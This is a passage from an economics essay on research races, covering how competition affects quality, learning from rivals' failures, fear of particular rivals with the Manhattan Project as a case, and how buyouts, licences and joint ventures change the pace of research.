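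Hill and Stein then estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before it started, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in actual citation rankings, but it does not depend on how well anyone did the work.

The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, leaving out structures from publicly funded groups with a different mission. The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, from a base of about 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. These times cover only the work after the X-ray measurements,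 because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing crystals.

Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, and most of it remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many protein shapes as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first.

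On low-potential projects, the two kinds of team produced similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but much faster among the scientists who compete for publication. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate makes high-potential projects more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality. They consider this estimate cautious because the publicly funded groups may also care somewhat about being first. The 0.4 figure is a better guide to the effect of racing than the raw 0.7, though the comparison depends on the assumption that important proteins are no harder for one kind of team than for the other.

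Scientists whose projects ended in a race finished about five months sooner, but the quality of their work was hardly any lower, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists rush because they fear a race, and that whether one happens is a poor measure of that fear.

They therefore ran an experiment to control the fear directly, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to submit in 11 months, and the others in 17. Those expecting a rival scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. The biologists may have intended to save most of the time in other ways, such as working longer hours, or may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip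 checks. A larger survey of ten fields found that competition shortened planned work in all of them and reduced checks in nearly all.

### Who rushes most

Hill and Stein's data cannot show whether leaders or followers rush more, because the scientists they studied work in secret and do not know who is ahead. In theory, which group rushes more depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress.

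If progress is secret, the slower competitor rushes more. Bobtcheff and colleagues model two researchers, one of whom has breakthroughs more often. The slower one has more to fear from its rival, so it spends less time developing its ideas. If quality again follows 1 − e^(−m) and the breakthrough rates are 1 and 0.5, then for ideas that arrive late in the race, the faster researcher's quality approaches 0.63 and the slower one's approaches 0.48. If the faster researcher gets even faster, the slower one rushes more. The faster one may then have to hurry too, so a larger advantage does not always lead to more careful work.

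If progress is public, rivals rush most when they are level. Suppose two researchers have the same idea at the same moment and both know it. Each wants to publish just before the other, so they end up spending no time on development. By the same reasoning, a leader can spend exactly as much time on development as its head start, because the follower becomes a threat as soon as it has anything to release. In the example, a leader half a period ahead would release at a quality of 0.39, and a leader one period ahead at 0.63. A lead of more than 2.4 periods doesn't raise quality any further, because the leader would stop at 0.91 anyway.

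A minimum standard protects quality for any lead smaller than that. If nobody can release anything with quality below 0.5, level rivals release at 0.5 instead of zero. A leader half a period ahead can wait until the follower reaches 0.5, and by then the leader's quality is 0.70.

Hill and Stein describe an early custom in structural biology that gave leaders time to finish their work. Once a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it alone to work out the protein's shape. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein do not measure whether teams did better work under the custom, so it gives no direct evidence of how leaders use a lead they know is safe.

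A follower that has already lost the race may do the most careful work, because it no longer has a rival to beat. In the example, if it can still collect 79% of the reward, it keeps working until it reaches a quality of 0.91. The structural biologists who carried on after a rival's release seem to have behaved this way.

### Which defects can be repaired

Rushing does less harm if someone can improve the work later without starting again. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of 350 species a year earlier, other researchers could have added the rest.

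By contrast, improving on a poor protein structure usually means starting again with new crystals. Suppose a team could produce a good structure in a year, but rushes and produces a worse one in six months. A second team that wants the good version usually has to spend the full year, so the field spends eighteen months on a year's work. A clinical trial can have the same problem. In AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers received half doses by mistake, and correcting the study would have meant recruiting new volunteers.

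Later structures eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Meanwhile, about 35% of the competing scientists' structures were not detailed enough for designing drugs, by one published standard. Hill and Stein estimate that redoing work since 1971 cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original, so the lower part of the range is more convincing. Even that may be too high if the second team saved time by starting from the first team's structure.

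For a commercial product, the corresponding test is whether an update can remove the defect. A firm that can fix its software cheaply after release may launch early and still reach the quality it would have reached without a rival, but a mistake in a machine's basic design may require a new machine. Some defects also cause harm before anyone can fix them. If a program leaks private data, for example, a later update does not undo the loss.

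In structural biology, the first team keeps the credit for its discovery while another team pays for the better structure. The expense of redoing the work therefore gives the first team no reason to slow down.

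## Allowing for doubt about whether the goal can be reached

In the races described so far, the competitors know that enough work will eventually succeed. In practice, some projects turn out to be impossible. In 1989, two chemists in Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* describes how other scientists rushed to repeat the experiment, mostly failed, and lost interest. When nobody knows whether a goal can be reached, competitors learn from each other's results as well as their own.

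### How failure lowers belief

Suppose a firm starts out 80% sure that a goal can be reached. If it can, the firm succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and if it can't, the firm never succeeds. Out of 100 such projects, 80 are possible and 20 are not. After two years, about 29 of the possible ones will still be unfinished, along with all 20 of the impossible ones. A firm that hasn't succeeded by then should therefore put its chances at 29 out of 49, or 60%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which in general gives

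p(t) = p₀e^(−ht) / (p₀e^(−ht) + 1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the starting belief, h the total hazard rate of everyone working on the project and t the time without a success.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 10 a year, there is no interest, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter. If the goal can be reached, a firm doing research succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. A firm that believes the goal is reachable with probability p therefore expects to earn prize money at a rate of 0.5 × 100 × p, or 50p, a year. It should give up when p falls to 20%, because 50p then equals the yearly cost of 10. If two firms race and see each other's failures, each learns twice as fast.

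| Years without success | Belief of a lone firm | Belief of each of two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 35% |
| 2.8 | 50% | 20% (both give up) |
| 5.5 | 20% (gives up) | |

The two firms give up in half the time, but together they have done as much work as the lone firm. In both cases there is a 5% chance that the goal was reachable and everyone stopped too soon. Doubling the prize to 200 would keep the lone firm going for only another 1.6 years, because by then its belief that the goal can be reached is falling quickly.

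Malueg and Tsutsui found that firms that can vary their effort slow down before they stop. In Hussain's version, a firm's effort is the effort it would make if it were certain the goal could be reached, multiplied by how sure it is, so a firm that is half sure works half as hard. Rivalry makes firms work harder at any given level of confidence, but it also makes their confidence fall faster. After two years in the example, a lone firm is 60% sure and each of two rivals is only 35% sure, so competition would have to raise effort by about 70% to make up for the extra pessimism. Hussain finds that more rivals mean more effort early in the race and less later.

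### When a rival's breakthrough is good news

A rival's progress can have the opposite effect. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a follower learns from a leader's breakthrough that its own position has worsened, but also that the project may not be as hard as it feared.

The two-step race shows how these messages combine. Suppose the firms are unsure whether the steps can be done, and completing one proves that both are possible. The table shows how hard each firm works while they are level, and how hard the follower works once its rival has completed a step.

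| Belief before the breakthrough | Effort of each before | Follower's effort after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

If the firms were more than about 70% sure that the goal could be reached, the follower slows down after its rival succeeds, as it did when there was no doubt. If they were less sure, it speeds up. At 50%, it works harder even though its position in the race is now worth slightly less, 0.05 instead of 0.07. At 40% or below, its rival's success leaves it better off.

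A leader that announces a breakthrough may therefore revive a competitor that was about to give up. Choi suggests this could help explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations. The effect depends on how much competitors learn from the breakthrough. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) finds that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful later drugs. So a leader probably gives away more by revealing something new than by revealing a small improvement.

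### When a rival gives up

Often a firm can see only whether its rival is still working. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each start with private evidence about how promising a project is. As long as both continue, each assumes that the other's evidence is fairly encouraging. When one quits, the other learns that its rival's evidence was less encouraging than it had assumed.

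Suppose a firm is 40% sure that the goal can be reached. It thinks its rival has a 5% chance of quitting this month if the goal is reachable and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the rival stays, the firm's belief rises to 43%. If the rival quits, the firm's belief drops to 18%, below the 20% at which the firm in the earlier example gives up. The firm then quits too, even though it has no competitor left, because the rival's exit doesn't raise its own chance of success in the next month.

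Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse", because the firm that stayed longer now wishes it had left earlier. A firm can also make the opposite mistake and quit too early. It then sees its rival carry on and realises that the rival's evidence must have been better than it had thought.

If all the evidence were public, a firm with high costs would normally leave well before one with low costs. Firms with different costs that quit at almost the same time may therefore have been relying on each other's judgement. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computers that teams in Japan, the United States and Europe began developing in the 1980s and all abandoned in the early 1990s. That case is ambiguous, though, because everyone could see that the few machines they produced were commercial failures.

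### Why dead ends stay hidden

A firm that learns an approach can't work has little reason to tell its rivals. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on a risky project and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. A firm that reaches a dead end switches without saying so, and has the safe project to itself while its rival keeps working on a risky project that can't succeed.

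The rival does learn a little from the silence. Firms announce successes, so a long period without an announcement suggests that the other firm may have found a dead end and moved on. If m is a firm's starting belief and λ its rival's rate of discovery, its belief after t years without news is

m / (1 + (1 − m)λt)

A fast rival's silence is more discouraging than a slow one's, because a fast rival would probably have found something by now if the goal could be reached. The slower firm therefore loses confidence sooner and may switch to the safe project even if the risky one would have worked.

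In a 2013 version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu apply the model to drug development, using figures based on industry reports. Both firms start out believing the risky drug has a 17% chance of working. After three years without news, the slower firm puts the chance at about 6% and switches away from it, while the faster firm still puts it at about 9%. For each successful risky drug, the firms spend a combined 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they shared their results. By keeping results secret, they lose about 12% of the value they could have produced together, nearly all of it because they repeat each other's dead ends.

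The loss is almost as large when the safe project has a net return of only $1. Even that return makes each firm prefer silence, since sharing a dead end brings it no benefit. A very small payment for reporting dead ends would therefore be enough to make firms share them, provided that somebody can verify the reports. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more, so patents are a less certain remedy.

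### Hiding results and sharing the prize

Someone who sets the rules of a race, such as a government offering a prize, can choose what competitors learn about each other. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) show that this choice should depend on how the prize is divided.

Suppose two contestants can each make one attempt in each of two rounds. They start out 80% sure the goal is reachable, and if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The prize is 100. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a contestant who failed in the first round and has not heard of any success.

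| Division of the prize | First-round results | Value of a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Public | 18.75 |
| Equal shares for all who succeed | Public | 18.75 |
| Winner takes all | Hidden | 12.5 |
| Equal shares for all who succeed | Hidden | 20.8 |

If an attempt costs 20, only the last arrangement keeps both contestants working. When results are public, a contestant who fails and sees the other fail is only 50% sure that the goal is reachable. When results are hidden, a contestant who fails is still 67% sure, because the other may have succeeded. That possibility is encouraging only if there is something left to win, and in a winner-take-all contest the prize may already be gone.

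Halac and colleagues find that a public winner-take-all contest produces at least as much innovation as any contest that differs only in how the prize is divided or only in what is disclosed. Changing both, by sharing the prize and keeping successes secret, can produce more, especially when the innovation is very valuable. However, their organiser wants only one success and can promise to keep quiet until the end. Most races have no organiser with that much control.

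### How drug developers react to failed trials

Drug development offers unusually good evidence of how firms respond to a rival's failure, because drug companies usually have to disclose their failures. In 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics, which was testing a drug that worked in the same way, stopped a melanoma trial, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own drug of this type.

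In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied whether this is common, using 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared how often firms ended projects in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such recent news.

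| What the failed drug had in common with the firm's own | Change in the rate at which firms ended projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Same mechanism, different disease | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

Firms ended about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even after the most relevant kind of failure, the great majority continued. A close rival's failure removes a competitor but is also bad news about the science, and the bad news clearly influenced firms more. Losing a competitor encouraged firms only when its drug used a different mechanism and the market had few other competitors.

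Two drugs that work in the same way may fail independently at about the same time. To check whether this explained the pattern, Krieger looked only at projects too young for the firm to have finished its own trial, and found similar results. Leaders reacted at least as strongly as followers. Firms with projects in phase III, where they have much more evidence of their own, did not react to phase II failures. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals saved or redirected more than $2 billion of research spending, but can't tell from the data whether firms were right to stop.

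Krieger also notes that silence may be a good sign about a rival's project in this industry, because failures are hard to hide. In Akcigit and Liu's model, by contrast, firms hide failures and publish successes. To interpret a rival's silence, a firm therefore has to know which kind of result the rival would hide.

### What a leader's pause tells a follower

When a leader slows down, a follower may infer that the leader has found a dead end, that it is worried about the consequences of succeeding, or that it has moved the work somewhere its rivals can't see.

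Suppose a follower is 50% sure that the goal can be reached, and then the leader stops work. The follower's new belief depends on when it thinks the leader would stop.

| When the follower thinks the leader pauses | Chance of a pause if the goal is reachable | Chance if it is not | Belief after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly after failures | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| For unrelated reasons | 20% | 20% | 50% |
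| Mostly after alarming successes | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The same pause by the leader could make one follower give up and convince another that the goal is close. If the leader explains that it is stopping because its results are alarmingly good, it may encourage its followers. If it says nothing, they may assume it failed and slow down too. A leader that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to let them believe it failed, so they should be wary of what it tells them.

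The leader could also be waiting for another firm to take the risk. *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) models firms that can copy each other's successes, so each would rather let another firm test its idea first. Suppose two firms each have an idea that is ready to test and has a 30% chance of working, a copied success earns each firm half as much as it would earn one firm alone, and the interest rate is 0.1. If neither firm is the obvious one to go first, the model implies an average wait of seven years before either tries.

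The leader's decisions about its staff and equipment are better evidence than its statements. A firm that has lost hope saves money by dismissing the team and closing the laboratory, whereas one that keeps paying for both probably expects to resume, or has never stopped. If the leader's researchers soon produce results in a neighbouring field, they may have moved because the original work was not going to succeed. Moscarini and Squintani treat quitting as a public, permanent step because rivals are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension. The follower may therefore learn nothing from a short pause, and if it sees the leader's effort only after a delay, the leader may be back at work before anyone has reacted.

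## Allowing for fear of a particular rival

A competitor may enter a race mainly to stop a particular rival from winning. Economists use the term identity-dependent externality for a gain or loss to a competitor that depends on which rival wins. Boosey and Brown's *Contests with Network Externalities* gives an example from baseball, in which the Boston Red Sox might be much happier to see a top player sign with San Diego than with the New York Yankees, who play in Boston's division.

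The second prizes discussed earlier were above zero, but for a competitor that fears the winner, the loser's payoff is negative. Suppose one firm in the one-step race would gain nothing by winning but would lose 0.5 if its rival won. The rival wants the usual prize of 1 and does not mind losing. If x is the fearful firm's effort, y its rival's and v the value of its place, then

0.1 v = x(0 − v) + y(−0.5 − v) − x²/2, with x = −v

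The fearful firm chooses an effort of 0.34, slightly less than the 0.36 a lone firm would choose when pursuing a prize of 1. Its rival chooses 0.60, and the fearful firm wins 37% of the time. If the rival dropped out, the fearful firm would stop at once.

### Fear in the two-step race

Now suppose each firm gains 1 by winning and loses 0.5 if the other wins. When both have one step left, the method used before gives 1.5x² − 1.4x − 0.1 = 0, so each chooses an effort of exactly 1. A level position is then worth nothing, because the hope of winning only just makes up for the danger of losing and the cost of the work. With a and A for the leader and b and B for the follower, as before, the equations for a one-step gap become

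0.1 A = a(1 − A) + b(0 − A) − a²/2, with a = 1 − A

0.1 B = b(0 − B) + a(−0.5 − B) − b²/2, with b = −B

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Efforts without fear | Efforts if a rival's win costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.35 each | 0.49 each |
| 1, 2 | 0.47 and 0.25 | 0.60 and 0.34 |
| 1, 3 | 0.37 and 0.05 | 0.38 and 0.05 |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.70 each | 1.00 each |

Fear makes a follower less discouraged when it is one step behind. It works about as hard as an unafraid firm does at the start, when the two rivals are level. It is also harder to drive out. In the earlier example, a fixed cost of 0.04 a year made the follower quit. A fearful follower facing the same cost stays, because quitting would leave it waiting for the loss it would suffer when its rival wins.

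Fear makes almost no difference to a follower two steps behind, because completing a step would only raise the value of its position from −0.39 to −0.34. The leader's chance of winning also hardly changes in any of these positions, because both firms speed up.

At the start, each firm's position is worth −0.08, so both would be better off if the race had never begun. But a firm that quit while its rival carried on would expect to lose 0.29, so neither gains by quitting alone.

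### How economists model caring who wins

Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, replaces the single prize with a list of values for each player, one for every possible winner. If vᵢⱼ is what player i gets when player j wins, pⱼ is player j's chance of winning and xᵢ is player i's effort, then player i's expected payoff is

pᵢ₁-weighted values summed over all winners, minus effort: Σⱼ pⱼvᵢⱼ − xᵢ

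With two players, fear of the rival adds little to the ordinary lottery contest beyond raising effort. A loss of 0.5 when the other side wins raises each side's effort from 0.25 to 0.375. With three or more, a player's effort depends on which rival it expects to win.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller whose customers fear one another. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country might get them.

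Suppose a weapon is worth 5 to each of three countries, and whichever country gets it would harm each of the other two by 4. The seller tells each country that a rival will get the weapon unless that country pays. Each will pay up to 4 to prevent this, so the seller collects 12 and keeps the weapon. If the seller sold the weapon instead, it could charge the buyer 9, which is the gain of 5 plus the 4 the buyer would pay to keep the weapon from a rival. The other two would pay nothing, because they would suffer the harm anyway. Jehiel and colleagues show that selling nothing is best whenever the total harm each buyer would do to the others exceeds the buyer's own gain.

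Ukraine signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and began dismantling its weapons. In 1994, it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards the dismantling. The case fits the model's pattern, though the model assumes that the seller can commit to carrying out its threats, even ones it would later prefer to abandon.

Klose and Kovenock (2015), in *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, study contests in which the highest effort always wins. They find that when externalities are small, only two players compete, as in the usual result. Larger externalities can produce several equilibria, and two identical players may end up with different payoffs.

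How effort turns into victory can also decide whether a compromise candidate has any chance. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) compares a lottery contest with an all-pay auction, using an example from Linster. Two players at opposite extremes face a third in the middle. Suppose each player values its own win at 1, a win by a neighbour at 0.5 and a win by the opposite extreme at 0.25. In the lottery contest, the middle player wins 20% of the time. In the all-pay auction, it stays out and never wins, even though its victory would give the three players the highest total value. It stays out because it would gain only 0.5 by winning instead of an extreme, while each extreme will spend up to 0.75 to stop the other.

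### When two competitors fear the same rival

If two competitors fear the same rival, each would like the other to do the work of stopping it. In another of Linster's examples, a lottery contest, players A and B each value their own win at 1 and a win by C at 0. If they also value each other's wins at 0, C wins a third of the time. If they value each other's wins at 0.8, both put in less effort and C wins 47% of the time.

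Klose and Kovenock show that the same players in an all-pay auction have several equilibria, which differ in who fights:

- A stays out while B and C compete. C wins half the time, and B's expected winnings only just cover its costs. A expects 0.4, because B's victories benefit it for free.
- B stays out and A fights, with the payoffs reversed.
- All three take part, and each expects about 0.22.

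A and B each prefer the equilibrium in which the other fights alone. So an idle competitor may fear C just as much as an active one does.

The same problem arises in a race. Suppose firms in the one-step race each lose 0.5 if a feared firm wins the prize, but do not want the prize for themselves. They then do not care which of them stops the feared firm.

| Firms opposing the feared one | Effort of each | Feared firm's chance of winning |
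|---|---|---|
| One | 0.34 | 63% |
| Two, each deciding alone | 0.28 | 54% |
| Two, under common control | 0.54 | 41% |

When the two opponents decide separately, each ignores how its work benefits the other, so a second opponent helps much less than it could. Both keep working here because a small effort costs almost nothing. If every unit of effort costs the same, a group member can free-ride completely, as in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025), where only one member of each group makes any effort.

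Boosey and Brown tested this kind of behaviour with 330 people, who competed in groups of six for 500 tokens. Players invested an average of 180 tokens when a win cost everyone else 400, 123 when it made no difference to losers who won, and 54 when a win gave everyone else 400. Theory predicted 125, 69 and 14. Players invested more than predicted in all three cases, but, as expected, they invested most when another player's win would hurt them and least when it would help them.

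In another version, the six sat in a ring and a win benefited only the winner's two neighbours. All six could invest moderately, or every second player could invest heavily while the rest invested nothing. Average investment fell below the level seen without the benefit only in the later rounds. Boosey and Brown suggest that players had trouble coordinating at first. Real competitors could have the same trouble if each waits for the other to oppose a common rival.

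### The race for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Scientists there had split uranium in 1938, and several physicists who had left Europe feared that the Nazis would use the discovery to build a weapon. In a March 1942 memo, the president's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, wrote that it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy succeeded first. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes this memo and other wartime documents, and concludes that the supposed German effort was what made the project urgent.

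The United States was also at war with Japan but did not fear a Japanese bomb. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) explains that officials thought Japan had too few qualified scientists and lacked the raw materials and industry to build one. They also had no sign that it was trying. The fear therefore depended on the rival's perceived ability as well as its hostility.

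The Americans were racing a competitor that had largely given up. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial programme. Houghton finds that Americans nevertheless believed Germany was well ahead. Big Think recounts that when the Alsos intelligence mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944, it found several German physicists disguised as medics. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

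If fear of Germany had been the only motive, work should have slowed after this discovery, but Makhijani finds that the discovery made no difference. Continuing for a few more months could be defended, since final confirmation came only when Alsos captured the German laboratories and scientists at the end of the war. But the project continued after Germany surrendered in the spring of 1945 and tested its first bomb that July.

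By then, other motives were strong enough to sustain the project. The war with Japan continued, and many people thought the bomb would save American lives by ending it quickly. Officials also had to justify the enormous cost. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed.

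Some of these motives may have been present much earlier. Minutes from May 1943 record a committee's general view that the best first target was a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. One reason was that the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani calls the evidence for an early focus on Japan fragmentary. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wrote in April 1945 that the target had always been Japan. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, he later claimed that Roosevelt was prepared in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany. Both statements could be true if attacking Germany would have been a change of plan.

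Leaders and staff can have different reasons for racing. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, told Makhijani that until Germany surrendered, he had believed it was the first target. Groves kept scientists out of discussions about how the bomb would be used and, according to Makhijani, used their fear of Germany to motivate them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was an exception. He had come to doubt that Germany could build a bomb, but he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had failed.

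In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that others stayed most often because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If Groves meant it, the Soviet Union had begun to replace Germany as a justification for the bomb before anyone had established that the German threat was over. Fear of a Soviet bomb is a weaker explanation for the haste of 1945, because even after the war American experts did not expect one before 1953.

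### Testing a claim of fear

Governments and companies, including AI developers, may say they are racing only because a dangerous rival would otherwise win. Their effort alone can't confirm this. The table gives a firm's best effort in the one-step race when it has no rival, when it faces a rival it fears, and when it faces a rival it doesn't fear. In both cases with a rival, the rival's effort is 0.70.

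| What the firm wants | No rival | Feared rival | Rival it does not fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize of 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A prize of 0.5, and to avoid a loss of 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Only to avoid a loss of 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

The three firms look much alike against an active feared rival. But the earlier incumbent protecting an old product would work equally hard against either rival, because it would lose its old profits whoever won.

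The following questions help to separate fear from other motives:

- Would the competitor stop if the feared rival stopped? Rotblat did, but the Manhattan Project did not. The answer is more informative if the competitor has said in advance what evidence would satisfy it, since it can always argue that the rival might be working in secret.
- Would it accept a win by a third party? A competitor that only wants to keep the prize from one rival should be willing to help a harmless competitor that is closer to finishing. If it treats every other winner as unacceptable, it probably wants the prize for itself.
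- Does it try to find out what the rival is doing? A competitor that will stop when the danger passes has a reason to look for signs that it has passed. The United States gave Groves control of atomic intelligence only in the summer of 1943, when its own project was already well under way.
- Does news about the feared rival change its effort more than similar news about others?
- Has the named rival changed while the work continued? A new danger may be real, but a competitor that always finds another rival to fear may have a different reason to continue.
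- Do the people who could stop the work share the fear? The sincerity of Los Alamos scientists was a poor guide to what the project's leaders would do.

A competitor that passes none of these tests may still have started racing out of fear. The Manhattan Project's leaders had good reason to worry about Germany in 1942, and their actions in 1945 do not show that the earlier worry was false.

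## Judging whether a deal will end the race

Rivals can also end a race by agreement. They usually gain jointly from this, because competition makes them work faster than a single owner of both would choose and makes the follower repeat work the leader has finished. The leader might buy the follower or sell it a licence to use the leader's findings. The two might also form a research joint venture, doing part of the research together and sharing the results. These deals have very different effects on the pace of research.

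### Buying the follower or licensing to it

In the two-step race, when the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader's position is worth 0.531 and the follower's 0.055, for a total of 0.586. If the leader buys the follower and closes the follower's project, it can take the last step without a rival, and its position is worth 0.642. The leader can therefore pay up to 0.11, and the follower should accept anything above 0.055.

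If the leader instead licenses its first step to the follower, both firms have one step left, and each firm's position is worth 0.304, for a total of 0.608. Before any fee, the leader loses 0.227 and the follower gains 0.249, so a fee between about 0.23 and 0.25 leaves both better off.

| What the firms do | Combined value | Efforts | Average wait for the invention, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 0.59 | 0.47 and 0.25 | 1.6 |
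| Leader buys the follower and closes its project | 0.64 | 0.36 and 0 | 2.8 |
| Leader licenses its first step | 0.61 | 0.70 each | 0.7 |
| Leader buys the follower and puts both laboratories on the last step | 0.73 | 0.27 each | 1.9 |

The first buyout delays the invention by more than a year, and the licence brings it forward by almost as much. An observer who learns that two rivals have reached a deal can therefore infer little about the pace of research without knowing the terms.

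Grossman and Shapiro point out that the firms would always do better if the leader bought the follower's laboratory and ran both than if they agreed a licence. They rule this out by assuming that nobody can sell a laboratory's assets. That assumption may be reasonable if the most valuable asset is the staff, who can leave.

A licence saves the follower from repeating the first step, and two laboratories can reach a given speed more cheaply than one if extra speed is expensive. But it also brings on the most intense part of the race, which the firms might have avoided. If staying in the race has a fixed cost of 0.04 a year, the follower quits, as before, and the leader alone is worth 0.56. Two licensed rivals would together be worth only 0.54, so they would not agree on a licence. At an interest rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, delay is so costly that a licence becomes worthwhile, with the two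 rivals together worth 0.42 against 0.35 for the leader alone. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, licensing was also more attractive when the interest rate was high or extra speed was very expensive, and, if the follower would have stayed in anyway, when the prize was small.

The prospect of a deal also changes how hard firms work before it. If both firms expect a buyout as soon as one gets ahead, each firm's effort on the first step rises from 0.35 to 0.39 if the leader will keep all the gain from the buyout, and falls to 0.32 if the follower will.

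A government could remove the follower without a deal by granting a patent on the first step. Once one firm held the patent, the two firms would together be worth 0.64, as with the buyout. But the loser would get nothing, so both would compete harder for the first step, with an effort of 0.46. At the start of the race, their combined value would be 0.37, hardly more than the 0.36 without the patent.

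### Joint ventures

Grossman and Shapiro also consider a venture that covers only the first step, after which the firms compete. In the example, the partners would run each laboratory at an effort of 0.20 instead of 0.35 and would together be worth 0.41 instead of 0.36. The venture postpones the race to the last step, where both firms work at an effort of 0.70.

The venture can even leave the firms worse off. With a fixed cost of 0.05 a year for each laboratory, the venture is worth 0.184 and open rivalry is worth 0.186. Without the venture, the firm that fell behind would quit, sparing both firms the final contest. Grossman and Shapiro found such cases when fixed costs were large or the prize was small.

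Firms may find it easier to share early results than late ones. *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* finds that they become less willing to share as they approach the market, unless competing there would leave both firms with very low profits or one firm is better at research. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) finds that industry-wide cooperation tends to benefit society when it concerns basic research and the members do not compete strongly in selling their products. But an agreement that lets members use each other's inventions for free reduces innovation, because a firm has less reason to invent something if its rivals will get it too.

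### Licences that discourage research

A firm can also license its current product to a rival so that the rival has less reason to develop a better one. Gallini (1984) proposed this motive for licensing in *Deterrence by market sharing*.

Suppose an incumbent does no research and earns 0.05 a year from an old product until a challenger completes the new one. The challenger, as the only firm doing research, works at an effort of 0.36. If the incumbent licenses the old product to the challenger and they split the 0.05 equally, the challenger's effort falls to 0.30 because it now has profits of its own to lose (the replacement effect). The licence is worth 0.058 to the challenger and costs the incumbent 0.047, so a fee between those figures leaves both better off.

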